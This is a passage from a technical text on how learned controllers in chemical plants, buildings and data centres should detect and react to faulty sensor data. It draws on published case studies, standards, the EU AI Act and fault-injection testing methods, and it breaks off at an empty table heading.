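If the thermometer may be wrong by up to 1.2 °C in either direction, the soft sensor can report that the reaction may be up to 8 per cent slower or 9 per cent faster than its best estimate. An operator who sees this range can wait for a laboratory sample before acting, but a controller can use the range only if engineers have designed the controller to do so.

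Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a controller that does use its uncertainty. DeepMind, Google and the building-technology company Trane tested it on chillers, which cool water for air conditioning, at two sites. Ten neural networks predict the effect of each possible action, and the software rejects the action if

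average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions > limit

If the limit is 45 °F (7.2 °C) and the average prediction is 44.5 °F, the action passes when the standard deviation is 0.3 and fails when it is 0.8. This makes the controller more cautious in unfamiliar situations. But all ten networks receive the same readings, so if a sensor is wrong, they may agree closely on a wrong prediction.

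Replacing a suspect sensor's reading with an estimate can create a hidden feedback loop. If the software estimates a tank's temperature from the heating power, which the controller sets, the controller is reacting to its own output. Colder feed would cool the liquid without changing the estimate, unless the software also receives the feed temperature.

Holding the last reading leaves the PID controller adding or removing heat, whereas holding the last output keeps the heating constant, so the tank settles at some temperature. A process that is unstable without control would not settle.

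Restricting what the controller may do limits the damage from a wrong reading. At its usual power, the heater warms the feed from 20 to 80 °C, so each per cent of that power raises the temperature by 0.6 °C. If the thermometer sticks at 79 °C and the controller may add at most 5 per cent, the liquid levels off at 83 °C instead of heating up until the shutdown system acts. But if the feed really becomes 10 °C colder, the same limit lets the liquid cool to 73 °C.

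Software outside the learned controller should enforce such limits. Bloor and colleagues note that the standard framework for constrained reinforcement learning typically satisfies constraints only on average, which is not enough for most engineering systems.

An operator who takes over needs to know which reading is in doubt and what the heater is currently doing. A shutdown also needs planning, because a state that is safe in one plant can be dangerous in another. Switching off the heater makes the tank safer, but switching off the cooling of a reactor that produces its own heat could cause an accident. Restarting can also be dangerous, as the explosion at Texas City showed.

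### How to switch, and when to switch back

A switch needs a trigger, such as a bad quality flag, a residual that stays above its limit for several readings, or a gap longer than the process tolerates. Temporary reactions also need a time limit. Suppose the system holds the tank's heating constant and the feed becomes 10 °C colder. If the tank has a time constant of an hour, the liquid has cooled after t minutes by

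10 × (1 − e^(−t/60)) °C

This reaches 1 °C after just over six minutes. If the process tolerates no more than 1 °C, the system should move to a stronger response after six minutes, even if nothing else has happened.

The heater should not jump when another controller takes over. Suppose the learned controller has set it to 60 per cent of its maximum, and a PID controller is on standby with a proportional gain of 4 %/°C. The reading is 0.5 °C below the setpoint, so the proportional term contributes 2 per cent. If the integral term still holds an old value of 45 per cent, the heating drops from 60 to 47 per cent at the switch. To prevent this, the standby controller resets its integral term in every cycle to

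integral term = current heating − proportional term = 60 − 2 = 58 per cent

It then takes over at exactly 60 per cent. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

Bumpless transfer also passes on the previous controller's mistakes. If the learned controller had set the heating to 90 per cent and the tank was already 5 °C too hot, the PID controller would also start at 90 per cent. With the integral gain of 0.1 %/(°C·min) used earlier, its integral term would lower the heating by only 0.5 percentage points in the first minute. Moving quickly to a fixed safe setting is better in that situation.

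If the system uses the same limit for leaving AI control and returning to it, it may switch back and forth. For example, it might leave AI control whenever two thermometers differ by more than 0.5 °C and return as soon as they differ by less. If the real difference is 0.5 °C and the noise is independent from minute to minute, the system switches about 30 times an hour. Hysteresis prevents this by using a stricter limit for the return, such as a difference below 0.3 °C for a whole hour.

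An alarm can stop while the fault remains. The second thermometer may have drifted as well, or the true temperature may have moved to the value at which the first one is stuck. Luo and colleagues therefore let their system hand over to the building's ordinary rules automatically, but required Trane staff to switch AI control back on by hand. This is cautious, but even a brief interruption leaves the AI off until someone is available to restart it. A plant could instead let the AI resume automatically after a network failure, at most once a day, and require a repair record before it resumes after a suspected sensor fault.

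The learned controller also needs preparation before it resumes control. If its input window still contains faulty readings, its first outputs may be wrong. It can compute outputs without applying them until the window holds only good data, and the system can then shift gradually from the fallback's output to the learned controller's.

### A fallback that reads the same thermometer

If the thermometer reads 1.2 °C too high, switching from the learned controller to a PID controller does not help, because the PID controller holds the liquid at 78.8 °C. If the thermometer is stuck at 79 °C, the PID controller keeps adding heat. The switch may also give operators false confidence, because the screen shows that a proven controller is running.

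Two controllers may depend on the same sensor, the same gateway, the same mistyped range in the PLC or the same data-cleaning software, so a single fault can affect both. Each fallback in the next table protects against only some faults.

| Fallback | AI output is absurd | Gateway fails | Control thermometer reads 1.2 °C high |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID in the PLC, same thermometer | Protects | Protects | No protection |
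| PID behind the gateway, second thermometer | Protects | No protection | Protects |
| PLC calculates heating from inflow and feed temperature | Protects | Protects | Protects |

The last option uses no tank thermometer, but its accuracy depends on the flow meter. If the meter reads 2 per cent high, the PLC supplies 2 per cent too much heat and the liquid settles at 81.2 °C. That error is as large as the faulty thermometer's, so this fallback is worthwhile mainly when the thermometer might be wrong by much more.

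The fallback needs a second control thermometer of its own rather than the shutdown system's, which must stay separate from the heating control.

A sensor that the AI shares with its fallback can be hard to take out of use. In the cooling system tested by Luo and colleagues, both the AI and the building's ordinary rules only request a water temperature, and each chiller uses its own built-in sensor to reach it. Handing control back to the rules therefore leaves a faulty chiller sensor in use.

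### Recalibration and laboratory corrections

Switching limits the damage for hours or days, but someone still has to correct the sensor. When a technician recalibrates the tank's thermometer after a year of drift, the reading falls at once from 80 to 78.8 °C. The PID controller responds by adding 4.8 per cent of heating, so it is better to switch the loop to manual before recalibrating and then return the liquid gradually to 80 °C. The technician should also record the error found before the adjustment. If the drift was steady, engineers can use this figure to correct the archived readings by subtracting 0.1 °C for each month since the previous calibration. If the error appeared suddenly, this correction would add errors to months of good data.

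A soft sensor can be corrected without touching the thermometer, by adding a correction c to its output and updating c with every laboratory sample:

c(new) = (1 − λ) · c(old) + λ · (laboratory result − model output at the time of sampling)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each laboratory sample changes the correction. Suppose the hidden drift makes the model estimate 50 grams of product per litre when the laboratory measures 46. With λ = 0.3, the correction goes from 0 to −1.2, −2.0 and −2.6 over the first three samples and reaches −3.5 after six. A larger λ would work faster but pass on more of the laboratory's random error to the estimate, from about 42 per cent at λ = 0.3 to all of it at λ = 1.

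These updates correct the estimate, but the liquid remains too cold. They can also cause a new error after the repair. Once the thermometer reads correctly and the liquid is back at 80 °C, the model needs no correction, but c is still −3.5. With one sample a day, c takes almost a week to shrink to −0.4. Engineers should therefore reset c when a technician replaces or recalibrates the sensor. They should also monitor c, since a correction that keeps growing in one direction is a sign of drift.

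Retraining goes further and changes the model. *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes* (Jourdan, 2024) lists wear, ageing or defective sensors, and changes in factory layout among the reasons why a deployed model loses accuracy. Automatic retraining kept the monitoring of a critical component effective on a company's pigment production line, where the data varied strongly between batches. That variation is part of normal production, but retraining on data from a faulty sensor builds the error into the model.

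### When an adaptive model learns the fault

Retraining can also prevent an alarm. For example, a year of thermometer drift might lower a tank's heating power by 2 per cent. If the model of heating power stays unchanged, its residual grows steadily and crosses the alarm limit of 1 per cent after six months. If software retrains the model every month on the latest month's data, each retraining fits the model to the lower power, as if the heater had become more efficient. The residual then never exceeds about a quarter of a per cent, so the alarm never sounds.

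An unchanged copy of the original model, running alongside the adaptive one, would still show the full 2 per cent. Engineers can also stop adaptation while they suspect a fault, or limit how far the model may change without approval.

Luo and colleagues report a real case in which a controller adapted to a sensor error. The chilled water had to stay at or below 45 °F, as measured by a main sensor in the shared pipe. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main one, so when the controller requested 45 °F, the main sensor showed 43 °F. The controller learned to request 47 °F instead, which brought the main reading to exactly 45 °F and saved energy.

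Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it is one if the main sensor is right. If the main sensor reads 2 °F too low, the water is actually at 47 °F and breaks the limit. The two cases look the same in the controller's data, and the paper does not describe a check against a reference thermometer.

The model can also keep applying the learned correction after the error is gone. If a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, a request for 47 °F produces water at 47 °F. The team retrained the model every day on all the data collected so far, but a day adds only about 300 examples to the roughly 10,000 from each previous month, so the old relationship may continue to dominate for some time. Luo and colleagues show a chiller sensor whose readings jumped when it was recalibrated, and they name such jumps as one reason learning from limited data was difficult.

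### Adjusting a soft sensor with maintenance logs

A shift log may contain what the readings lack, for example that a technician replaced a pressure transmitter on Tuesday. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, use such records in a method called ROAM. The soft sensor itself stays unchanged, so a plant does not have to validate it again. ROAM adds a correction to its output, made up of five possible causes:

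- a constant sensor offset
- a scaling error
- a hidden change in load
- a faster or slower process response
- a changed relationship between the model's internal state and the target quantity

At the start of each new operating period, a large language model reads the logs, information about the process and initial diagnostic signals. For each cause, it gives a direction between −1 and 1, a strength and a confidence. The product of direction and strength becomes the first estimate, and low confidence makes that estimate more uncertain. As laboratory values and other evidence arrive, a calculation much like the Kalman filter updates the estimate without further use of the language model. A "risk gate" shrinks the correction when the evidence is uncertain or the situation is far from anything in training. In the extreme case, it leaves the original soft sensor's output unchanged.

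The team tested ROAM with seven types of soft sensor on two processes, a simulated penicillin fermentation and a test environment based on a 50-metre settling tank for mining waste in Nanjing. The next table shows mean absolute errors for the settling tank, in the paper's units, with a GRU as the soft sensor. Hidden changes include a chemical dosing failure. The sensor faults are a pressure bias, a flow scaling error and a delayed pressure signal.

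| Version | Hidden process changes | Sensor faults | Visible load changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged soft sensor | 22.957 | 2.341 | 0.672 |
| Correction from laboratory values only | 20.461 | 2.197 | 0.661 |
| All evidence except the language model | 18.468 | 1.862 | 0.556 |
| Full ROAM | 18.329 | 1.752 | 0.551 |
| ROAM without its gates | 5.306 | 1.725 | 0.731 |

The full method reduced the error by 20 per cent for hidden changes and by 25 per cent for sensor faults. The language model contributed only about 3 per cent of the reduction for hidden changes and just under a fifth of the reduction for sensor faults. Replacing it with another company's model changed the errors by at most 5 per cent. Laboratory values alone provided more than half of the reduction for hidden changes, so a plant could first try a simple correction based on laboratory values.

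Without the gates (last row), ROAM did only 0.06 worse than the unchanged soft sensor on visible load changes, while its error for hidden changes fell by a further 13. In this test, the gates therefore prevented more improvement than harm, though they might prove more valuable in other situations.

For sensor faults, the type of soft sensor affected the error more than ROAM did. ROAM reduced the error for five types and increased it for two, the transformer and XGBoost. XGBoost without ROAM had an error of 0.051, compared with 1.430 for the best of the other types with ROAM.

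Zong and colleagues state that the method needs usable records, works less well when several things change at once, and does not guarantee an improvement. They also recommend longer tests in closed-loop production. Slow ageing is difficult for ROAM because it starts without an event that someone would log.

### Learned cooling in data centres and buildings

Much of the evidence on how AI controllers in real operation deal with bad data comes from the companies that built them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), published on DeepMind's website, describes an AI system that Google gave direct control of the cooling in several data centres in 2018. Every five minutes, the system receives data from thousands of sensors and chooses the actions that should use the least energy. According to the company, it discards actions in which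 it has low confidence, and both the cloud software and the local control system check the rest against safety limits. If the AI violates a limit, control passes smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can return to the conventional rules at any time.

Most of these measures check the AI's commands or their results. A false temperature reading can lead to a command that is wrong but within every limit, and the post does not explain how the system checks the readings.

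Google accepted lower savings in exchange for safety. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the earlier version, which only advised operators, had cut cooling energy by around 40 per cent. Gamble and Gao report savings of about 30 per cent for the version that controlled cooling directly, and say they deliberately restricted its operating range. The two figures may have different baselines. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public primary source, but Luo and colleagues, several of them from Google and DeepMind, describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one used there.

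Their paper on the two building sites, also a company account, is much more open about bad data. The team found missing values, impossible readings, sudden jumps, stuck sensors and mismatched units. It recalculated some values from other variables and excluded from the training data any it could not repair. In live operation, automatic checks caught many problems, and the software filled short gaps with earlier readings from a configurable period. The team discovered other problems only by watching the controller closely or noticing that the building had ended AI control, which it did automatically when the AI broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or produced no action.

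Luo and colleagues report energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent in three-month tests, in which the AI and Trane's tuned rules controlled the cooling on alternate days. They excluded the two hours after each change of controller, so the savings do not account for any extra energy used because of switching. They do not report how often the AI lost control because of bad data.

### A learned controller at a distillation column

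At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a reinforcement-learning controller from the automation company Yokogawa operates two valves on a distillation column. Operators used to adjust these valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. In a press release, Yokogawa (2022) announced that the AI had run the column for 35 days. A year later, Yokogawa (2023) reported that steam use was 40 per cent lower than under manual control and that the plant had decided to adopt the system permanently. These are claims by Yokogawa and the plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials.

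Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 conference report produced with Yokogawa's sponsorship, describes the plant's safeguards for the AI. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's proposals and entered the accepted ones by hand. Since then, fixed rules have limited its actions, the existing alarms and interlocks have stayed active, and operators have been able to stop the AI. An ENEOS manager told the conference that the AI "was never the only safety barrier" and that it had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

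Handing control back to operators can be difficult. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls that during the 35 days, operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. A fast fault would leave no time to call, so operators need clear authority in advance to stop it themselves. Conventional automation had not managed these valves, so stopping the AI presumably means adjusting them by hand again. After four years, operators may be out of practice.

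The companies' accounts also differ on whether the model needed replacing after changes to the plant. According to the 2023 press release, the same AI model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. According to the later case study, a new version began operating in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Both may be true if they refer to different shutdowns, but the press release is weak evidence that the model still works after sensors are recalibrated or replaced.

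Yokogawa's 2022 release mentions planned responses to malfunctions of the AI system and a check of how the model would have acted during past problems. None of the four accounts explains what happens when the column's level transmitter drifts or sticks. If operators stop the AI but keep using the same transmitter, they rely on the same faulty readings.

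## Describing the reaction in specifications, standards and law

Suppose the supplier of the tank's learned controller promises in the contract that it is "robust to sensor faults". Nobody can test this promise, because it doesn't specify which sensor is faulty, the type and size of the fault, or how much damage is acceptable. The supplier could choose an easy test, such as soft clipping, which did little damage in the benchmark by Brandt and colleagues. If a biased thermometer makes the liquid settle at 78.8 °C, the buyer cannot point to a temperature limit in the contract that the controller has broken.

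Engineers can specify in a table how the system should react to each expected fault. The reactions can range from reporting a wider uncertainty to shutting down safely.

### Three entries for the tank

The limits below follow from the earlier examples where possible. The rest are assumptions.

| | Thermometer bias | Level gap | Stuck inflow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Control thermometer | Level transmitter | Inflow meter |
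| Fault | Sudden bias | No new readings | Same value repeated |
| Severity and duration | 1.2 °C too high, until repair | All readings lost for six minutes | True flow differs by 20 litres a minute, until repair |
| Detection time | 15 minutes | 75 seconds after the last reading | 10 minutes |
| Required reaction | PID controller takes over, using the second control thermometer | Estimate the level from both flows and report the growing uncertainty; if a seventh reading is missing, stop feed, outflow and heating | Calculate inflow from outflow and level change; block the fallback that sets the heating from the inflow |
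| Permitted loss of performance | Liquid at most 1.2 °C too cold before the switch; hourly average within 0.5 °C of 80 °C from one hour after it | Estimate off by more than 10 cm in at most 1 gap in 20 | Soft sensor's degradation ratio at most 1.5 |
| Condition for return | Repair recorded, then thermometers within 0.3 °C of each other for an hour | Three current readings in a row with a good flag | Repair recorded, then inflow agrees with the mass balance for an hour |
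| Responsible | Technician repairs, shift supervisor approves the return | Shift operator | Technician repairs, shift supervisor approves the return |

A technician can test the first entry with a stopwatch by adding 1.2 °C to the reading at 10:00. The alarm has to come by 10:15, and the PID controller has to take over. Checking the permitted loss requires a separate, calibrated thermometer, because the controller can hide the bias. If the table does not say where to measure the loss, the system can pass the test on the faulty sensor's own readings.

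The detection time also needs a severity. Ten identical readings in a row reveal a frozen flow meter within ten minutes, however wrong its value is. But if the meter uses a deadband, identical values are normal, and the software has to use the mass balance instead. In a tank with a floor area of one square metre, an error of 10 litres a minute makes the level rise or fall by 1 cm a minute more than the balance predicts. The level also wanders at random, by about 2 cm in one minute and 2√n cm in n minutes. The error amounts to three standard deviations of this wandering when

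n = 3 × 2√n, or n = 36 minutes

For an error of 20 litres a minute, the same calculation gives 9 minutes. A promise of detection "within ten minutes" therefore means little unless the supplier also states the size of the error.

### Faults and conditions outside the table

Each entry assumes that only one thing is wrong. If the inflow reading is stuck 20 litres a minute too low and the level readings then stop, the error in the level estimate grows by 2 cm a minute and reaches 12 cm after six minutes. If a gateway restart interrupts the level and both flow readings together, no estimate is possible. Twenty entries would make 190 pairs, too many to write out. Engineers can list the combinations that have a common cause, such as a gateway restart, and set a default for the others, such as stopping the tank when two entries apply at once.

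The table also needs a default for unlisted faults. It might require the PID controller to take over, and the operator to investigate, after any alarm without its own entry. This default helps only if something raises an alarm, so the table should also list known faults that no check can detect, such as identical drift in all the thermometers, with a calibration interval in place of a detection time.

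The table should state the operating range it covers, because its assumptions can fail even when the plant is working normally. During start-up, for example, a slow thermometer lags behind the rising temperature and triggers the comparison alarm although nothing is broken. The six-minute limit for the level holds only while the outlet pump is running. The table should also name the model version and sensor types it covers, so that someone reviews it after the model is retrained or a sensor is replaced.

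Software can check some of these conditions itself. The *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from Germany's national standards body DIN and its electrical engineering counterpart DKE, recommends industrial trials of "conditional safety certificates". Engineers attach conditions to a guarantee and the system checks them while it runs, so the guarantee doesn't have to assume the worst case at all times. For the level, the guarantee would be six minutes while the pump runs and both flow readings arrive, and shorter otherwise.

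### Gaps in the German roadmap

More than 570 experts contributed to the second edition, DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It lists 24 needs in industrial automation, and three of them concern the table above:

- Need 05-09 asks for metrics and methods to assess data quality, and for ways to validate the results. DIN and DKE found no standardised methods for this.
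- Need 05-13 asks for tests that show how built-in AI changes the quality of a machine or component, and whether this affects its functional safety.
- Need 05-14 asks for arguments and metadata that can support a claim of trustworthiness, including methods to verify that control over a production site is effective. The evidence needs continual review, because technologies and processes change.

None of the three specifies a type of sensor fault, a severity or a detection time, so a committee could meet need 05-13 without testing a stuck sensor.

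The industrial chapter mentions sensors in two places. It warns that sensor data in operation may differ so much statistically from the training data that the model is no longer valid. It also notes that plants replace sensors with newer ones over time, and DIN and DKE consider it unclear how anyone will then verify the system. This is a practical problem, because a new thermometer in the tank can cause errors in a soft sensor that has adapted to the old one's bias.

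Neither edition's industrial chapter covers interrupted or late data, and the closest passages are about transport. In the 2020 edition, DIN and DKE want business partners to be able to tell whether data come directly from the real world or were calculated by an AI system. They also want standards to define how good data must be before a machine may process them autonomously. In a plant, a missingness mask and a quality flag would serve these purposes. The 2022 chapter on mobility adds noise and interfering signals to its definition of robustness and raises the question of when a system needs redundant data.

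### Standards published since

DIN's progress report *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (December 2024) links the roadmap's general recommendations to specific projects, many of them run jointly by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The next table covers the projects most relevant to the tank's problems.

| Document | Subject | Status |
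|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259, parts 1 to 5 | Data quality for analytics and machine learning | Published in 2024 and 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of robustness assessment for neural networks | Technical report, 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for proving robustness | Standard, 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI | Technical report, 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Follow-up to TR 5469, with requirements | Still a draft in early 2025 |
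| DIN SPEC 92005 | Quantifying uncertainty in machine learning | Published by December 2024 |
| DIN SPEC 91527 | Monitoring AI systems while they run | In development in December 2024 |

ISO/IEC 5259 comes closest to meeting need 05-09. Its second part defines measures for qualities such as accuracy, completeness, consistency and currentness, and other parts describe how an organisation manages them. The measures do not set pass marks, so a plant has to choose its own. They can also miss faults that matter in a control loop. If ten of 60 readings are missing, completeness is 83 per cent. Backfilling raises it to 100 per cent, even though the live system never received those ten readings in time. A stuck channel also counts as fully complete and consistent. Measuring the accuracy of the tank's thermometer still requires a reference thermometer.

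On robustness, the 2020 roadmap described neural networks as very susceptible to small changes in their inputs and called for research into mathematical proofs of their properties. ISO/IEC 24029-2 provides a method for such proofs. An engineer defines a range of inputs, and software tries to prove that the network's output stays within a limit throughout that range. For the soft sensor, the proof might show that an error of up to 1.2 °C in the temperature input changes the estimated concentration by at most 4 grams per litre. A proof covers every error in the range, whereas a test covers only the errors tried. However, the proof applies only to the network and does not cover physical effects, such as the liquid cooling because a controller acted on the wrong reading. The 2020 roadmap also noted that the project behind this standard had no particular link to industrial applications.

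Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system reacting correctly, for example with a shutdown at 95 °C. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. According to the first roadmap, people often wrongly believe that the standard prohibits AI from SIL 2 upwards. There, DIN and DKE considered a revision absolutely necessary because there are no clear rules on what evidence an AI system must provide.

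ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives some orientation by sorting AI according to its use. The strictest case is AI that makes automatic decisions within a safety function. At the other end is AI that cannot influence the safety function because the two are sufficiently separate. The tank's learned controller lies between these cases. It is not part of the shutdown system, but if it overheats the liquid more often, the shutdown system has to act more often. The report also divides AI technology into three classes:

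- Class I: existing safety standards are sufficient.
- Class II: they are not, but additional measures can close the gap.
- Class III: no known measures can close it.

A deep neural network would usually need at least class II treatment, for example with a monitor and a simpler fallback. The monitor is then the difficult part to design. DIN and DKE warn that simple limits on an AI system's behaviour are often set without regard to the situation and restrict performance unnecessarily. The heater limit in the earlier example had this effect when the feed became colder.

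A technical report contains information but no requirements, so a supplier cannot comply with TR 5469 as it can with a standard. Standards are voluntary until a contract or a law refers to them. A plant operator can make ISO/IEC 5259 binding on its supplier with one sentence in the purchase agreement, but it still has to add its own limits.

### The agencies' advice on operational technology

The 2025 guidance by CISA and eight partner agencies, including Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, is also advisory. Its four principles are to understand AI and its risks, decide whether a particular use in the plant is justified, set up governance with continual testing, and build in oversight and safe failure. Under the last principle, operators should include AI failures in their incident response plans, where a fault-reaction table would fit naturally.

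The guidance is more useful for assigning responsibilities than for setting limits. A plant could follow all four principles and still have no figure for how long the controller may run without a level reading. The agencies wrote for many industries, so they could hardly have given one.

### Which control systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding law, but its duties on data and robustness apply only to high-risk systems. An industrial control system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first is as a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that falls under the EU laws in the Act's Annex I and needs an assessment by an outside body. The second is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses. The list includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity,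 but it does not include chemical production.

Both routes depend on the term "safety component", which the European Union narrowed in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus. According to its seventh recital, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Systems that serve only automation, performance optimisation or convenience do not qualify. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide, explains.

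The following classification applies these rules to some examples. It is a reading of the law and no substitute for legal advice.

| AI system | Probably high-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller that holds the tank at 80 °C for product quality | No, its purpose is automation | – |
| AI that optimises a power station's fuel use | No, its purpose is optimisation | – |
| AI that protects a water network from dangerous pressure | Yes, under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
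| AI safety component of pressure equipment that needs outside assessment | Yes, under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| AI that stops a robot when a person approaches | Yes, if the machine needs outside assessment, but separate machinery rules apply | Depends on those rules |

The tank's controller can overheat the liquid if its thermometer sticks, but it is probably not classed as high-risk because its provider intends it to make a good product. Even an AI shutdown system for the tank would be high-risk only if it were part of a product covered by Annex I. Safety therefore depends more on the separate, conventional shutdown system and on the plant-safety laws that apply with or without AI.

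The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union justified the changes partly by the late arrival of standards, which had made compliance harder than expected.

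Summaries of the law differ on machinery. The National Law Review groups it with medical devices among the regulated products whose deadline moved. The Omnibus also moved machinery to another section of Annex I. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by the French occupational-safety organisation EUROGIP, concludes that the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI therefore no longer apply to machinery directly. Instead, the European Commission must add health and safety requirements for such AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation, under the article reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. A robot manufacturer needs to watch for those additions as well as the 2028 date.

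Providers and users of AI at work, including ordinary controllers, must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. Before the Omnibus softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. For the tank, training operators on the fault-reaction table would be a sensible way to meet the current duty.

### What Articles 10 and 15 require

Article 10 covers the data a provider uses to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must manage how they collect and clean the data, state their assumptions about what the data measure, and identify gaps. One such assumption, unstated in the tank's archive, is that the controlled reading equals the temperature of the liquid.

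The article does not cover the readings that arrive during operation, but Article 26 partly does. It requires a company that uses a high-risk system to ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the company controls them. The company must also assign human oversight to competent people, which corresponds to the last field in the tank's table.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in operation, the provider must also address the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A controller that learns from a biased thermometer fits this description well, though the wording seems aimed at other kinds of bias.

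"As resilient as possible" is no easier to test than "robust to sensor faults". Article 9 helps because it requires tests against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. However, the Act lets the provider choose the thresholds, so two suppliers could both comply even if their systems' detection times are very different. The limits in the contract may therefore matter more to a buyer than a statement that the system complies with the Act.

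European standards are supposed to make the duties more precise. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the Commission has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, but it may also prove compliance in another way. The project for a robustness standard, EN 18229-5, began on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The robustness duty was originally due to apply two days earlier.

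## Testing the reaction with injected faults

To test an entry in the tank's fault-reaction table, engineers create the fault artificially and measure what the system does. They can inject the fault into recorded data, a simulation, real hardware, or a copy of the software that runs beside the plant. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and similar systems, treats logged data, simulation and real operation as providing different evidence, and warns that a result from one cannot replace a result from another.

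### Choosing faults and severities

Maintenance records are the best place to start when choosing faults to inject. If a technician noted that the thermometer read 1.2 °C high before adjustment, the note gives the type, direction and size of a real fault. Counting such notes gives a rough frequency. But the records contain only what someone noticed, and a drift that the control loop masked may have left no entry. Engineers should therefore add faults based on how each sensor ages, and gaps taken from the log of arrival times.

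Code for injecting faults is available in MuViS-C, SensorFault-Bench and the fault-injection package of the hydraulic-actuator study, among others, but the fault severities should come from the plant. For the tank, the largest bias in MuViS-C would be 1.5 °C, so a test on that scale would not include a thermometer that reads 6 °C low.

Some injected faults should be slightly too small to trigger the alarm. If the alarm sounds when two thermometers differ by more than 0.5 °C, a bias of 0.4 °C can go unnoticed for years, and the test should show whether the process tolerates it.

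Each test also needs a record that lets someone else repeat it. *EAST* (2026) injects faults into digital twins, which are simulations of a specific system, checked against its recorded data. It stores the class of hazard, the injection method, its settings and the random seeds. By reusing the seeds, engineers can run the tank with and without the fault under identical feed changes and noise, as the smart-building study did for its five controllers.

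### From recorded data to the running plant

| Stage | What it adds | What it still cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Real noise and ordinary disturbances | How the plant responds to the controller |
| Closed-loop simulation | The effect of each action on later readings | Errors in the simulation itself |
| Hardware | Real transmitters, PLC and network | The real process |
| Beside the plant | Live data, including faults nobody planned | How the plant responds to the new controller |

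*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) shows why a simulation is not enough. A learned controller in the heating network of a research factory ran stably but performed significantly worse than in simulation. Even after calibration against measured data, the simulation's two-day energy totals were off by 6 per cent for electricity and 5 per cent for gas. Several calibrated parameters had also reached the limits of their permitted ranges, which the team takes as a sign of errors in the model or the measurements. In the tank, 5 per cent of the heating power corresponds to 3 °C. A controller with a good thermometer would correct this error, but a fallback that calculates the heating from the inflow would not.

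Hardware tests feed a physical signal into the real instruments. In *Validation Of Smart Sensors For AI-Based Condition Monitoring In Industry*, Schneider and Lehmann describe such a test for sensors that detect valve damage from vibrations. They first measured the vibrations in an ultrapure water supply with high-end equipment for four weeks. In the laboratory, they then reproduced these vibrations with a shaker and recorded them with the cheaper sensors intended for the plant. The comparison showed how much of the signal the cheaper sensor and its small computer preserved.

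This stage is also suitable for testing timing faults. *FaultGene* (2026), which tests self-driving software on real computing hardware, delays the timestamps in sensor streams. If a delay is longer than the perception software tolerates, the reading counts as lost. *FaultGene* also flips single bits in the processors, a fault that recorded sensor data cannot contain.

In the last stage, the new software receives live readings and logs what it would have done, while the existing controller runs the plant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, calls this shadow mode and recommends following it with a limited trial of real control. Full operation should wait until engineers have tested switching back to the existing controller.

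### The thermometer entry, stage by stage

According to the table, the system has 15 minutes to detect a sudden 1.2 °C bias and switch to the PID controller, which uses the second thermometer. The liquid may be up to 1.2 °C too cold before the switch. Starting an hour after the switch, its hourly average temperature must be within 0.5 °C of 80 °C. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when the two thermometers differ by more than 0.5 °C for ten minutes in a row.

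Engineers add 1.2 °C to the control thermometer's recorded readings at many random moments and measure how long the detector takes to raise an alarm. They also run the detector on the unaltered data. This reveals that the entry sets no limit on false alarms, so a detector that always raised an alarm would pass. The engineers therefore add a limit of one false alarm a month.

The simulation shows what happens to the liquid. The figures below assume that the tank has a time constant of an hour and a process gain of 1 °C/%. They also assume that the learned controller behaves like a PI controller with gains of 4 %/°C and 0.1 %/(°C·min), and that the switch happens at the last permitted minute.

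| Minutes after the fault | Event | Liquid |
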